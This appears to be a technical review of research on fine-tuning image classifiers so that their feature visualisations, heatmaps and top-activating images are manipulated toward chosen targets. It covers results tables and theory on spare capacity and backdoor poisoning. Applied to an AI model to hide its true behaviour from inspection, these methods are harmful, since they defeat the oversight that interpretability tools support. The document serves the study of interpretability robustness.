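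The ten units were those for the first ten classes on ImageNet's list, which are all fish or birds. Units for other spiders and other dogs seem more likely to change, because they respond to features that the wolf spider or the Dalmatian also has. The test therefore doesn't rule out side effects on the classes most closely related to the unit and its target.

### What happens as α changes in ResNet-50

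Bareeva and colleagues repeated the wolf spider experiment at many values of α, the weight on preservation. The table shows some of the results.

| α | Accuracy | AUROC | LPIPS (lower is closer) | CLIP similarity (higher is closer) | MSE (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.13% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 76.07% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
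| 0.70 | 75.77% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.64 | 75.13% | 1.00 | **0.59** | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.62 | 74.83% | 1.00 | **0.59** | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 71.52% | 1.00 | 0.63 | **0.72** | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 66.58% | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 21.97% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 30.19% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.21% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.54 | **0.09** | **0.11** |
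| 0.01 | 0.14% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.53 | **0.09** | 0.07 |

LPIPS is best at α = 0.62 to 0.64, where accuracy is still about 75%. CLIP similarity peaks at α = 0.50, where accuracy is 71.52%. At α = 0.50, the picture may look more like a generic Dalmatian but less like the target photograph. Either setting is defensible, depending on whether the aim is to reproduce the photograph or its subject.

MSE and SSIM are best at α = 0.05, where the network classifies only 0.21% of photographs correctly. At that setting, LPIPS is worse than before fine-tuning and CLIP similarity is almost back to its starting value, so the visualisation has not come usefully closer to the target. The SSIM is also only 0.11, on a scale where identical images score 1. MSE and SSIM probably improve because the damaged network produces a flatter picture, which would score better on both measures in the target's plain areas.

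The two measures of damage also conflict. At α = 0.20, accuracy is down to 21.97% but AUROC is still 0.97. Reducing α to 0.10 raises accuracy by eight points but lowers AUROC to 0.90. The wolf spider unit can evidently still rank photographs well in a network that no longer classifies them accurately.

High values of α fail because they give the manipulation loss too little influence. At α = 0.90, fine-tuning barely changes the gradients near the starting noise, and the search ends where it usually does. Lowering α from 0.70 to 0.64 sharply raises CLIP similarity, from 0.53 to 0.69, while reducing accuracy by only 0.64 points.

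Low values give the manipulation more weight, so it is less obvious why they fail. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that with little to preserve the original behaviour, fine-tuning changes the activation drastically across the whole input space. Very steep gradients may then appear around the landing zone and carry the search away from the target. The random transformations in the ResNet-50 search probably make this worse, because they keep moving the image out of the tunnel into regions where only the preservation loss limits changes to the activation.

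A low α does not always make the image worse, however. In a small digit classifier that Bareeva and colleagues steered without random transformations, the LPIPS distance to the target was only 0.04 at α = 0.001, but accuracy had fallen from 99.67% to 19.39%. This is weak evidence of susceptibility, even though the distance alone would place it among their best results, because a network that no longer has to classify anything can store the target image.

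### Comparing two networks

Each fine-tuned network has two measurements, its distance to the target and its change in accuracy. If one network ends closer to the target than another and loses less accuracy, it was easier to steer at the settings used. If it ends closer but loses more accuracy, these measurements don't show which network was easier to steer, because the other might have come just as close with the same loss of accuracy.

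A single pair of LPIPS distance and accuracy loss can be misleading, as the ResNet-50 results show. At α = 0.70, the distance is 0.67 and accuracy has fallen by 0.36 points. At α = 0.40, the distance is almost the same, 0.66, but accuracy has fallen by 9.55 points. Both results come from the same starting network, but if they came from two different architectures, a reader might conclude that one was far more fragile than the other.

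A fairer comparison would be to fine-tune each network at many values of α, set a limit on the accuracy loss, and compare the smallest distances within that limit. For ResNet-50, the smallest LPIPS distance in the table is 0.67 with a limit of half a point and 0.59 with a limit of one point. The comparison should cover several limits, because the network that is easiest to steer with almost no accuracy loss might not be the easiest when a loss of five points is acceptable.

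The values of α also need to be close together. Bareeva and colleagues describe searching broadly first, for example over 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9, then refining the search around the best result. On ResNet-50, testing only those four values would have given a best LPIPS of 0.63 and lowered accuracy by 4.61 points, missing the setting that reaches 0.59 and lowers accuracy by one point. A more carefully searched network can therefore look easier to steer than it really is. Choosing α on one set of images and reporting accuracy on another would avoid a further bias toward lucky settings.

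Even at equal accuracy loss, distances are comparable only if the target, image size and visualisation procedure are the same. Before fine-tuning, the LPIPS distance to the target was 0.69 for ResNet-50 but 0.25 for VGG-9, so a low final distance on CIFAR-10 is partly due to starting closer to the target. Reporting the distance before and after steering shows this difference. Fine-tuning each network several times with different random seeds would also show whether the gap between two widths or depths is larger than the variation between runs of the same network.

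## What theory says about capacity and targeted change

Several theorems formalize parts of the intuition that larger networks should be easier to steer. Most show that suitable weights exist, but not whether fine-tuning would find them. Other theorems concern networks whose weights stay fixed, and some of these suggest that larger networks can be more stable.

### Which functions a network can represent

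Steering requires a function that follows the hill inside the tunnel and the original activation everywhere else. Bareeva and colleagues argue that a sufficiently wide or deep network can approximate this function, citing the universal approximation theorem that Hornik, Stinchcombe and White published in 1989. The best-known form of the theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to within any chosen margin of error.

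The theorem does not give the number of units, so it can't be used to rank two networks of known size. It also concerns the function's values, whereas the search follows its slope. The required function isn't quite continuous, because the hill and the original activation generally have different heights at the wall of the tunnel. A network can only connect the two heights with a steep slope in a thin layer around the wall.

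A larger network can compute every function a smaller one can, because it can set the weights of its extra channels to zero and use its extra layers to pass their input through unchanged. So the best possible result on a given steering task cannot get worse as the network grows. In practice, though, each network has to preserve its own original behaviour, and networks of different sizes learn different behaviour. This gives them different steering tasks, so the argument doesn't settle which one will end closer to the target.

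Eldan and Shamir (2016), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, constructed a function that a fairly small network with three layers of weights can approximate. To approximate the same function, a network with two layers needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Bareeva and colleagues cite this result to support the claim that deeper models can approximate more complex functions.

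It gives little reason to expect depth to help with the hill. Eldan and Shamir's function depends on the distance from the origin and switches back and forth as that distance grows. The hill depends on the distance to the target in a much simpler way:

‖t − q‖² = (t₁ − q₁)² + (t₂ − q₂)² + … + (t_d − q_d)²

Here d is the number of values in an image. Each term involves only one coordinate, so a two-layer network can approximate it with a few units and then add up the terms. At ten units per coordinate, a CIFAR-10 image would need about 31,000 units, which is a lot, but the number grows linearly with d rather than exponentially. Confining the hill to the tunnel is harder, and depth may help there, but Eldan and Shamir's theorem does not cover that case. The theorem also compares two layers with three, whereas every network in the size experiment has at least nine.

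Memorisation bounds concern how many numbers a network can fit. Bubeck and Sellke point out in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that solving n equations generally takes only n unknowns, so fitting n arbitrary numbers should take about n parameters. Steering requires a specific gradient, with about 3,072 components, at each point in the tunnel. By this estimate, the shallowest ×64 network, with 9.2 million weights, could match arbitrary gradients at about 3,000 points, and the shallowest ×8 network, with 144,000 weights, could do so at about 47.

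Counting gives a worst case, in which the numbers a network must match follow no pattern. Here the gradients all follow from the formula γ(t − q), so the target image and one constant determine the whole hill. The count also overstates the capacity needed to preserve the network's existing scores. Ten scores for each of 50,000 training pictures make 500,000 numbers, more than the ×8 network has weights, yet that network matches all of them before fine-tuning begins because they are its own scores.

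### Spare capacity and planted labels

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied the capacity a classifier has left over once it can do its ordinary job. They focused on backdoors, in which mislabelled training examples teach a classifier to give a chosen label to inputs that carry a particular mark, while it still classifies ordinary inputs correctly.

They define the memorisation capacity of a class of classifiers, relative to a correct classifier h*, as the largest number of sets of inputs that meet two conditions:

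- no two sets overlap;
- for every way of giving each set one of two labels, the class contains a classifier that assigns those labels and still agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability 1.

The second condition means that ordinary data almost never fall in these sets. Otherwise, one of the two labels would conflict with h*.

In two theorems about this capacity, Manoj and Blum count only sets of marked inputs. They prove that a successful backdoor exists if the capacity is at least one and that none can succeed if it is zero.

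The second theorem has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a backdoor succeeds. If marked inputs had a positive probability of appearing in ordinary data, the altered classifier would mislabel them and so fail on ordinary data. Marked inputs must therefore have probability zero. But then the class contains two classifiers that agree on ordinary data and disagree on marked inputs, so the capacity is at least one, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

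Suppose a classifier takes the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in all ordinary data. The weight w₂ then has no effect on ordinary inputs, and this spare capacity can be used to set the labels of other points. More generally, if the data lie in a flat s-dimensional part of a d-dimensional space, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least d − s. If the data instead fill a solid convex region, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have no memorisation capacity, because any tilt of the boundary mislabels some ordinary points.

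Spare capacity can also exist when the data fill the whole space. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the correct label switches four times over that range and the class allows up to ten switches. Giving a single point the opposite label uses two switches, one on each side, so the six unused switches give a capacity of at least three.

These examples show that spare capacity depends on the data and the task as well as on the classifier. Manoj and Blum also show that spare capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Making a network larger can raise this limit but does not necessarily increase spare capacity. It cannot reduce spare capacity relative to a given h*, because the larger network can still compute everything the smaller one could.

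### From planted labels to planted visualisations

The tunnel resembles a set of marked inputs because ordinary photographs almost never fall inside it, except perhaps near the target. The reasoning behind the second theorem therefore also applies here. If no available function matches the original on photographs but differs from it in the tunnel, any successful steering must change how the network responds to photographs.

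In practice, however, steering can tolerate some loss of accuracy, so even a network with no spare capacity can move its visualisation toward the target. The theory therefore suggests that a small network will face a worse trade-off between accuracy and steering rather than fail outright. The sixteen-network experiment broadly fits this, since accuracy fell much less in the widest networks.

The first theorem applies less well to steering. A backdoor needs one label for a set of inputs, while a steered visualisation needs a gradient with thousands of components at every point along the path. A unit could separate the tunnel from photographs perfectly and still have gradients that lead away from the target. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds a classifier that makes no training errors, which gradient-based fine-tuning does not guarantee. Steering without loss of accuracy therefore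 requires some spare capacity, but the theorem does not show how much is enough.

### Freedom away from natural images

Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) assume that these images form a smooth surface with s dimensions inside the d-dimensional space of all images, where s is much smaller than d. Training determines how a classifier's score changes along this surface, but not perpendicular to it.

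They illustrate this with a classifier for loan applications. Suppose the inputs include income and tax paid, and tax is always 40% of income. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score does not change any applicant's score, because the term in brackets is always zero. But it changes the gradient of the score by 400 for income and by −1,000 for tax.

Their main theorem extends this to curved surfaces and arbitrary classifiers, for heatmaps based on the gradient at each natural image. For any classifier and any target heatmap, there is another classifier that gives identical outputs on the whole surface and whose heatmap differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most s/d.

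The bound comes from splitting the gradient into two parts. The new classifier's gradient can match the target exactly in the d − s directions perpendicular to the surface, so errors can occur only in the s directions along it. Anders and colleagues scale the gradients so that each squared error is at most 1, which makes the average over all d directions at most s/d. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of s slightly above 10, which would make the bound about 0.013.

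The theorem's second classifier is a smooth function rather than a network of a particular size, so the result doesn't depend on width or depth. Heatmaps depend on gradients at natural images, where preserving the classifier's behaviour fixes both the score and s components of the gradient. Preservation fixes neither far from natural images, where most of the gradients used in feature visualisation are computed. If the visualisation's path ends near natural images, there is less freedom to change the function, because it has to join smoothly with its original values there.

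Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved a result about visualisations themselves. If natural images and the images along the search path never overlap, some network behaves like one unit on natural images and like a different unit during the search. Let y be the activation of the original unit and x the activation of the unit whose visualisation should appear, both zero or positive. Let z be 1 for natural images and 0 for images on the search path. The combined unit computes

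max(0, x − kz) + max(0, y + kz − k)

where k is at least as large as x and y. When z is 0, the first term is x and the second is zero. When z is 1, the first term is zero and the second is y.

Computing z takes an extra classifier that separates the two kinds of image. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network can do this but doesn't specify how large it must be. Geirhos and colleagues trained such a classifier to 99.49% accuracy. Adding the switch to every last-layer unit of Inception-V1, an ImageNet network, lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.15% to 68.74%. Fine-tuning cannot add components, so it would have to create something equivalent by changing the existing weights.

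Unmodified networks already process visualisations and photographs differently. Geirhos and colleagues compared activations in each layer of Inception-V1. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for photographs of a class were about as different from those for that class's visualisation as from those for photographs of other classes. Keeping the responses to photographs fixed may therefore constrain the search path only weakly.

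Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what anyone can infer about a unit from a visualisation. They consider an ideal visualisation, which shows the images that activate the unit most and least, along with both activations. Guessing the midpoint of the two activations for every other image gives an error of at most half their range. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting activations from the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any unit, some other unit has the same ideal visualisation, and the method is wrong about that unit by at least half the range on some image.

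A second theorem shows that the visualisation cannot even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Such a guarantee requires strong knowledge about the unit, for example that its activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

These theorems apply to networks of every size, and the second unit may belong to a larger network than the first. They show why a visualisation alone cannot establish what a unit does, but they don't show that visualisations are less reliable for wide networks than for narrow ones.

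### Where a convolutional network might store the target

Bareeva and colleagues argue that for a network's visualisation to be steered toward a target image, the network must distinguish that image from all others, so its weights must in some sense store the target. A single filter as large as the image could store the whole target, and Geirhos and colleagues used such a filter to make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. Ordinary networks have a limited number of small filters, and pooling discards detail. Bareeva and colleagues therefore hypothesise that the visualisation should match the target more closely when a network has more filters and they are larger relative to the image.

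The table compares the number of weights in the first layer's filters with the number of values in an image.

| Network | Values in the image | Weights in first-layer filters | Weights per image value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-style, ×8 | 3,072 | 216 | 0.07 |
| VGG-style, ×64 | 3,072 | 1,728 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 9,408 | 0.06 |

This is only a rough guide, because later layers contain far more weights and could also store parts of the target. But it shows why the hypothesis favours width over depth. Widening a network adds filters to every layer, including the first, while adding layers leaves the first unchanged.

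The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Bareeva and colleagues point to the closer matches on small images and in wider networks. But the small-image experiments also used no random transformations, and the wider networks were wider in every layer. Widening only the first layer, or enlarging its filters while keeping the total number of weights fixed, would be a more direct test.

They also suggest that a network could reuse features it has already learned. A network that responds to spotted fur, eyes and green balls could represent a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball as a combination of the three. This would reproduce the target's subject more readily than its exact layout. How well it worked would depend partly on what the network had learned, not just on the number of filters.

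### Theory for networks with fixed weights

For a network with fixed weights, the theory concerns how quickly the output score changes as the image changes. The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖, the rate of change in the score f between two images x and x′. If it is small, only a large change to the image can change the score much.

Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, a result they call the law of robustness. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples, each with d values, more closely than the noise level, this constant must be at least of the order of √(nd/p). Keeping it small therefore takes about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting the examples alone.

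A simplified version of the proof uses random labels of +1 and −1:

1. In many high-dimensional datasets, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost every input. The chance that one such function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
2. Ignoring small differences and logarithmic factors, a model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) functions.
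3. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This chance is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

The result depends only on the total number of parameters, so it doesn't separate width from depth. In the sixteen-network design, widening the shallowest network from ×8 to ×64 multiplies its weights by 64 and lowers the bound by a factor of 8. Going from the shallowest network to the deepest at a fixed width lowers the bound by a factor of at most 1.5. Because this is a lower bound, it implies that a small network must be steep somewhere but doesn't guarantee that a large one will be smooth.

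Later work has relaxed the assumptions. The first step of the proof requires data that satisfy isoperimetry, a property of idealised data such as random points on a sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) obtains a weaker limit, √(n/p), for any bounded data. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs, which include most classifiers, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses.

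Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, analysed width and depth separately. They estimated how much the output changes on average when an image moves to a random point nearby. Their main results concern fully connected networks in "lazy" training, where the weights barely move from their random starting values. With He initialisation, a common way of choosing those values, the average change per unit of distance is at most of the order of

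√(L³m/d) · exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

In this formula, L is the number of layers, m is the width, d is the number of input values and o is the number of outputs.

As width grows, the square root in the first term rises, but the exponential eventually shrinks the term towards zero. The bound therefore rises, then falls and levels off. As written, the formula peaks at a width of m = L³/2, which is 500 for a ten-layer network, but it omits constants that could move the peak.

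The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. With He initialisation, the bound grows as a power of the depth. LeCun initialisation draws the hidden layers' weights from a distribution with half the variance, which multiplies the bound by about 0.71 for each layer beyond the second. But smaller starting weights also shrink the scores from layer to layer, and a less sensitive score doesn't make a classification more secure if the gaps between scores have shrunk too.

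Earlier analyses by Huang and colleagues (2021) and Wu and colleagues (2021) concluded that robustness falls as very wide networks get wider. Zhu and colleagues argue that their bound, which covers both narrow and wide networks, helps reconcile those results with the law of robustness. It is an upper bound on sensitivity, so a rise in the bound does not prove that actual sensitivity rises. For networks whose weights move substantially during training, Zhu and colleagues' results on width cover only two-layer networks, where extra width improved robustness.

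### Why a robust network can still be easy to steer

The law of robustness and the results of Zhu and colleagues describe how a network's output changes when the image changes but the weights stay fixed. How easily a network can be steered depends instead on which other functions it could compute if its weights changed.

Two classifiers can be equally robust before fine-tuning even though only the larger one is easy to steer. In the earlier example, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is always zero in the data. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the Lipschitz constant is 1, and a search for a high score moves along x₁. Fine-tuning can raise w₂ to 5 without changing the score of any ordinary input, and the search then moves mostly along x₂. A smaller classifier with only the weight w₁ = 1 also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but fine-tuning cannot redirect its search without changing the scores of ordinary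 inputs.

A larger network can therefore be both smoother and easier to steer. More parameters let it fit the training data without steep slopes and may also leave more freedom to change its response to other inputs. Steering may still affect robustness. In the example, raising w₂ to 5 increases the Lipschitz constant from 1 to √26, or about 5.1, so a robustness test run before fine-tuning would not describe the fine-tuned network.

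## Comparisons between different architectures and datasets

When Bareeva and colleagues steered their sixteen VGG-style networks toward a photograph of a goldfish, the wider networks generally came closer to it and lost less accuracy. They also steered five networks that differ in many ways besides size, and among these the larger networks ended up farther from their targets.

### Five networks, from digits to photographs

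The smallest of the five networks is a six-layer convolutional network that classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST. VGG-9 classifies CIFAR-10 pictures, and ResNet-18 classifies TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small pictures. ResNet-50 and ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, classify full ImageNet photographs. The table shows each network before and after fine-tuning, at the trade-off weight α that Bareeva and colleagues chose for it.

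| Network and dataset | Parameters (millions) | Image side (pixels) | Accuracy (%) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, MNIST | under 0.5 | 28 | 99.67 → 98.98 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 9.2 | 32 | 86.33 → 85.15 | 0.25 → 0.16 | 0.03 → 0.33 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 11.3 | 64 | 71.89 → 71.40 | 0.59 → 0.34 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
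| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25.6 | 224 | 76.13 → 75.13 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 306 | 224 | 76.97 → 76.06 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.08 → 0.08 |

The final LPIPS distance rises with each increase in network size. Differences in accuracy loss do not explain this. With the tested α that brings each network closest to the target while lowering accuracy by at most one point, the distances are 0.07, 0.14, 0.34, 0.59 and 0.73, in the same order. The last figure is the distance at which ViT-L/32 started.

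The networks rank differently by change in distance. ResNet-18 moved 0.25 closer to its target, more than any other network. The two smallest networks moved only 0.04 and 0.09 closer, but they started much nearer to their targets. LPIPS also seems to understate how well steering worked on the digit network, where SSIM rose from 0.04 to 0.75. LPIPS is hard to interpret on images this small.

### Why the larger networks came less close

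The larger networks in this group mostly had to reproduce larger images. VGG-9 has about 3,000 parameters per value in a CIFAR-10 image, ResNet-18 has about 900 per value in its images, and ResNet-50 has about 170. Across these three networks, the total number of parameters rises while the number per image value falls, so their results are compatible with the controlled experiment, which kept image size fixed.

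The first layer shows the same trend. ResNet-18 has 0.14 first-layer weights per image value, between VGG-9 (0.56) and ResNet-50 (0.06), as Bareeva and colleagues' hypothesis about filters would predict.

Relative size does not explain all five results, however. The digit network has fewer than 600 parameters per image value and made the best copy, perhaps because its target was a plain cross. ViT-L/32 has about 2,000 and made no progress toward its target.

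Other conditions changed along with size:

- The searches on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-L/32 used random transformations and the Adam optimiser, while the two smaller networks used plain gradient ascent.
- ViT-L/32 used the manipulation loss that compares the activation's height with the intended hill, while the other four used the one that compares slopes.
- The preservation loss covered the full training set for the three smaller networks but only part of ImageNet for the other two.
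- Every network had a different target image.

Bareeva and colleagues tested different target images on ResNet-18 with everything else fixed, but they report no such measurements for the other three conditions, so the separate effects of those three are unknown. Together, differences like these can have a large effect even when the network's size stays the same. VGG-9 has the same design as the shallowest ×64 network in the controlled experiment, and Bareeva and colleagues steered the cat unit in both. At an α of 0.01, the accuracy losses were similar, at 4.4 points for VGG-9 and 4.9 for the other network, but VGG-9 ended at an LPIPS distance of 0.15 and the other network at 0.03.

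The targets differed (the word "FAKE" for VGG-9 and a photograph of a goldfish for the other network), as did the fine-tuning schedules and search settings. The goldfish may also have been closer to the original visualisation. Whatever the cause, the gap of 0.12 is almost as wide as the range across the sixteen networks (0.02 to 0.17).

Two transformers of similar size also gave very different results. CLIP ViT-L/14, the image encoder of a large CLIP model, has about 300 million parameters and takes the same image size as ViT-L/32. Bareeva and colleagues steered one of its internal features, which responds to rifles, toward a photograph of a penguin. CLIP similarity to the target rose from 0.60 to 0.88, whereas for ViT-L/32 it went from 0.51 to 0.50.

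Parameter count cannot explain the difference in similarity score. The score may favour CLIP ViT-L/14, because it is computed by another CLIP model that probably represents pictures in a similar way. CLIP ViT-L/14 also uses smaller patches, 14 pixels wide instead of 32, which may help it represent detail.

Feature visualisation can work poorly on large networks even without manipulation. *VITAL* (2025), which proposes a new visualisation method, reports that on both ResNet-50 and ViT-L/32 the standard Fourier method produces repetitive patterns that people find hard to interpret. If feature visualisation has trouble producing a clear image of a unit's own class, it may also have trouble producing a target image, regardless of the network's capacity.

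A fairer comparison would at least use the same number of search steps across networks. Bareeva and colleagues used 200 steps for ResNet-18, 500 for ResNet-50 and 2,000 for ViT-L/32. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses 1,000 steps for every network, from MobileNet (4.2 million parameters) to the transformer ViT-B/16 (86 million). Both 2025 studies compare visualisations across architectures, but neither measures how easily fine-tuning can change them.

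### What the visualisation copies from the target

The five networks also reproduce different parts of the target. Bareeva and colleagues call the results for the digit network and VGG-9 near-perfect copies. The measurements support this better for the cross than for the word "FAKE". At the chosen α, the word's SSIM was only 0.33, and the visualisation matched the caption "an image of the word fake" no better than before fine-tuning.

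For ResNet-18, the target was a photograph of a combine harvester. The visualisation kept the photograph's overall composition, colours and some cloud-like textures. CLIP similarity rose from 0.64 to 0.75, but SSIM stayed below 0.1, so the two images were not similar at the pixel level.

For ResNet-50, the visualisation shows the Dalmatian's eyes and spotted fur and the green of its tennis ball, but does not arrange them as in the target photograph. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks applying the same filters across the whole image, which makes them respond similarly to the same features in different places. A different arrangement of the target's features can therefore activate the unit almost as strongly as the target itself.

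ViT-L/32 did roughly the opposite. Its target was a photograph of sea lions on rocks. The steered visualisation has a similar layout, with sea-lion-like shapes in a rocky scene against a blue background, but the details differ. Alignment with a caption describing sea lions on beige rocks rose from 0.23 to 0.29, while alignment with a caption for broccoli, the unit's real class, fell from 0.28 to 0.25. A second visualisation method, which constrains the size of the Fourier coefficients, also produced pictures that matched the sea-lion caption better than the broccoli one.

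Whether steering worked on ViT-L/32 therefore depends on the aim. Fine-tuning changed what the visualisation seems to show, enough to mislead someone who reads it as evidence about the unit, but it did not bring the picture closer to the chosen photograph by LPIPS or CLIP similarity. Any ranking of architectures by a single measure will partly reflect whether they copy pixels, textures or layout.

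### Changing the target image or the unit

Bareeva and colleagues tested whether the choice of target matters by steering the "gondola" unit of the TinyImageNet ResNet-18 toward ten different images. They kept all other settings fixed, so the network's size could not affect the result.

The unnatural targets worked less well. One was plain grey, the average of the images from which the search starts. The search has almost no distance to cover to reach this target, so the tunnel shrinks to a small ball around the grey image. Random transformations easily move the image out of that ball, into regions where fine-tuning has not shaped the gradients. A plain pink image and a sketch of a dog also gave poor results.

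Natural photographs worked better, whether or not they came from the network's training set, which made no substantial difference. Fine-tuning can therefore steer the visualisation toward a photograph the network has never seen. Several of the resulting pictures, including those for a tiger, a nail and a cockatoo, still had fine, repetitive patterns.

The closest match was a photograph of a bird on water, whose outline resembles a gondola. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that the unit already responded to similar shapes, so fine-tuning had less to change. This fits their idea that a network with limited capacity reuses features it has learned. However, they offered this explanation after seeing the result and based it on one image. A stronger test would rate how similar many targets are to the unit's class before steering begins.

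If the explanation is right, the choice of target should matter most in small networks, because a wide network could store even an unfamiliar image. Bareeva and colleagues suggest something similar, but they tested the ten targets on only one network. The controlled experiment used only the goldfish as a target, so it cannot show whether the advantage of width depends on the target.

Changing the unit made much less difference. Bareeva and colleagues steered each of the first ten output units of ResNet-50 toward the Dalmatian photograph. Distances fell from 0.69–0.73 to 0.59–0.61, and CLIP similarity rose from 0.49–0.57 to 0.65–0.72. Accuracy typically fell by 0.6 to 1 point, and AUROC stayed at or above 0.99 for every unit.

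The choice of unit therefore probably does not explain why ResNet-50 is farther from its target than the smaller networks are. However, all ten units represent fish or birds, and Bareeva and colleagues did not repeat the test on a narrower or shallower network.

### Swapping the heatmaps of two classes

Heo and colleagues earlier compared architectures using heatmaps instead of feature visualisations. They built pictures that contain both an African elephant and a fire engine, then fine-tuned three ImageNet networks to swap the two explanations, so that the elephant heatmap would mark the fire engine and vice versa.

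The experiments used two kinds of heatmap, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM. LRP passes a class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units that contributed to it. Grad-CAM combines the activations of a late convolutional layer with the gradients of the class score.

For each of 200 test pictures, the elephant swap counted as successful if the new elephant heatmap had a rank correlation at least 0.5 higher with the original fire-engine heatmap than with the original elephant heatmap. The fire-engine swap used the same test with the classes reversed. The table gives the success rate for the elephant heatmap first and the fire-engine heatmap second, each for the kind of heatmap that the fine-tuning targeted.

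| Network | Parameters (millions) | LRP swaps | Accuracy loss with LRP | Grad-CAM swaps | Accuracy loss with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 144 | 94.5%, 95.0% | 1.1 points | 1.0%, 70.0% | 1.2 points |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 34.0%, 31.5% | 1.4 points | 76.0%, 87.5% | 0.2 points |
| DenseNet121 | 8 | 0%, 0% | 2.5 points | 4.0%, 0% | 2.7 points |

Heo and colleagues conclude that the explanations swapped clearly in VGG19, nearly swapped in ResNet-50 and did not swap in DenseNet121, and they suggest that this is related to model complexity. They do not define complexity or test the suggestion. The LRP results fit if complexity means parameter count, since explanations swapped most often in VGG19, which has the most parameters, and never in DenseNet121, which has the fewest. DenseNet121 also lost the most accuracy, so better-preserved accuracy does not explain why its explanations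 did not swap.

The Grad-CAM results follow a different order. ResNet-50 swapped more often than VGG19 for both classes and lost less accuracy, although it has less than a fifth as many parameters. Heo and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to move each heatmap to the edge of the picture, suppress its most important pixels, or shift its centre. In all three tests, success with LRP fell from VGG19 to ResNet-50 to DenseNet121, but success with Grad-CAM never followed that order.

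Parameter count is also a poor way to rank these three networks. About 124 million of VGG19's parameters are in its fully connected layers, which leaves 20 million in its convolutional layers. ResNet-50 has 23.5 million parameters outside its final layer, so it is slightly larger than VGG19 when fully connected layers are excluded.

As depth increases from 19 to 50 to 121 layers, the total parameter count falls, so the LRP results could equally mean that deeper networks are harder to manipulate or that networks with more parameters are easier to manipulate. The networks also connect their layers differently: ResNet-50 adds each block's input to its output, while DenseNet121 passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block. LRP has to divide relevance among these extra paths, which may make its heatmaps harder to control.

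The zeros for DenseNet121 may overstate its resistance. Heo and colleagues note that their threshold is conservative, and some of DenseNet121's heatmaps visibly changed without passing it. These heatmaps also depend on how the network processes real pictures, whereas the search for a feature visualisation mostly passes through unnatural ones. An architecture may therefore resist one kind of manipulation but not the other.

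### Replacing the photographs that most excite a channel

Researchers also interpret channels by looking at the real photographs that activate them most. In their 2024 study of this method, Nanfack and colleagues fine-tuned networks to simultaneously lower the activations of the top ten photographs for every channel in a layer, so that other photographs would replace them. To keep accuracy near its original level, they reduced the weight on manipulation whenever it fell by more than half a point.

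Two scores measure the change. One uses CLIP to compare the content of the old and new top photographs, and a higher value means a greater change. The other is the rank correlation between a channel's old and new responses, later used for ProxPulse.

| Network and layer | Change in content | Rank correlation | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 0.249 | 0.530 | 56.2% |
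| EfficientNet, a late layer | 0.262 | 0.503 | 77.5% |

The two networks were about equally easy to manipulate, although EfficientNet is a much newer and more accurate design. Nanfack and colleagues also report similar findings for ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32.

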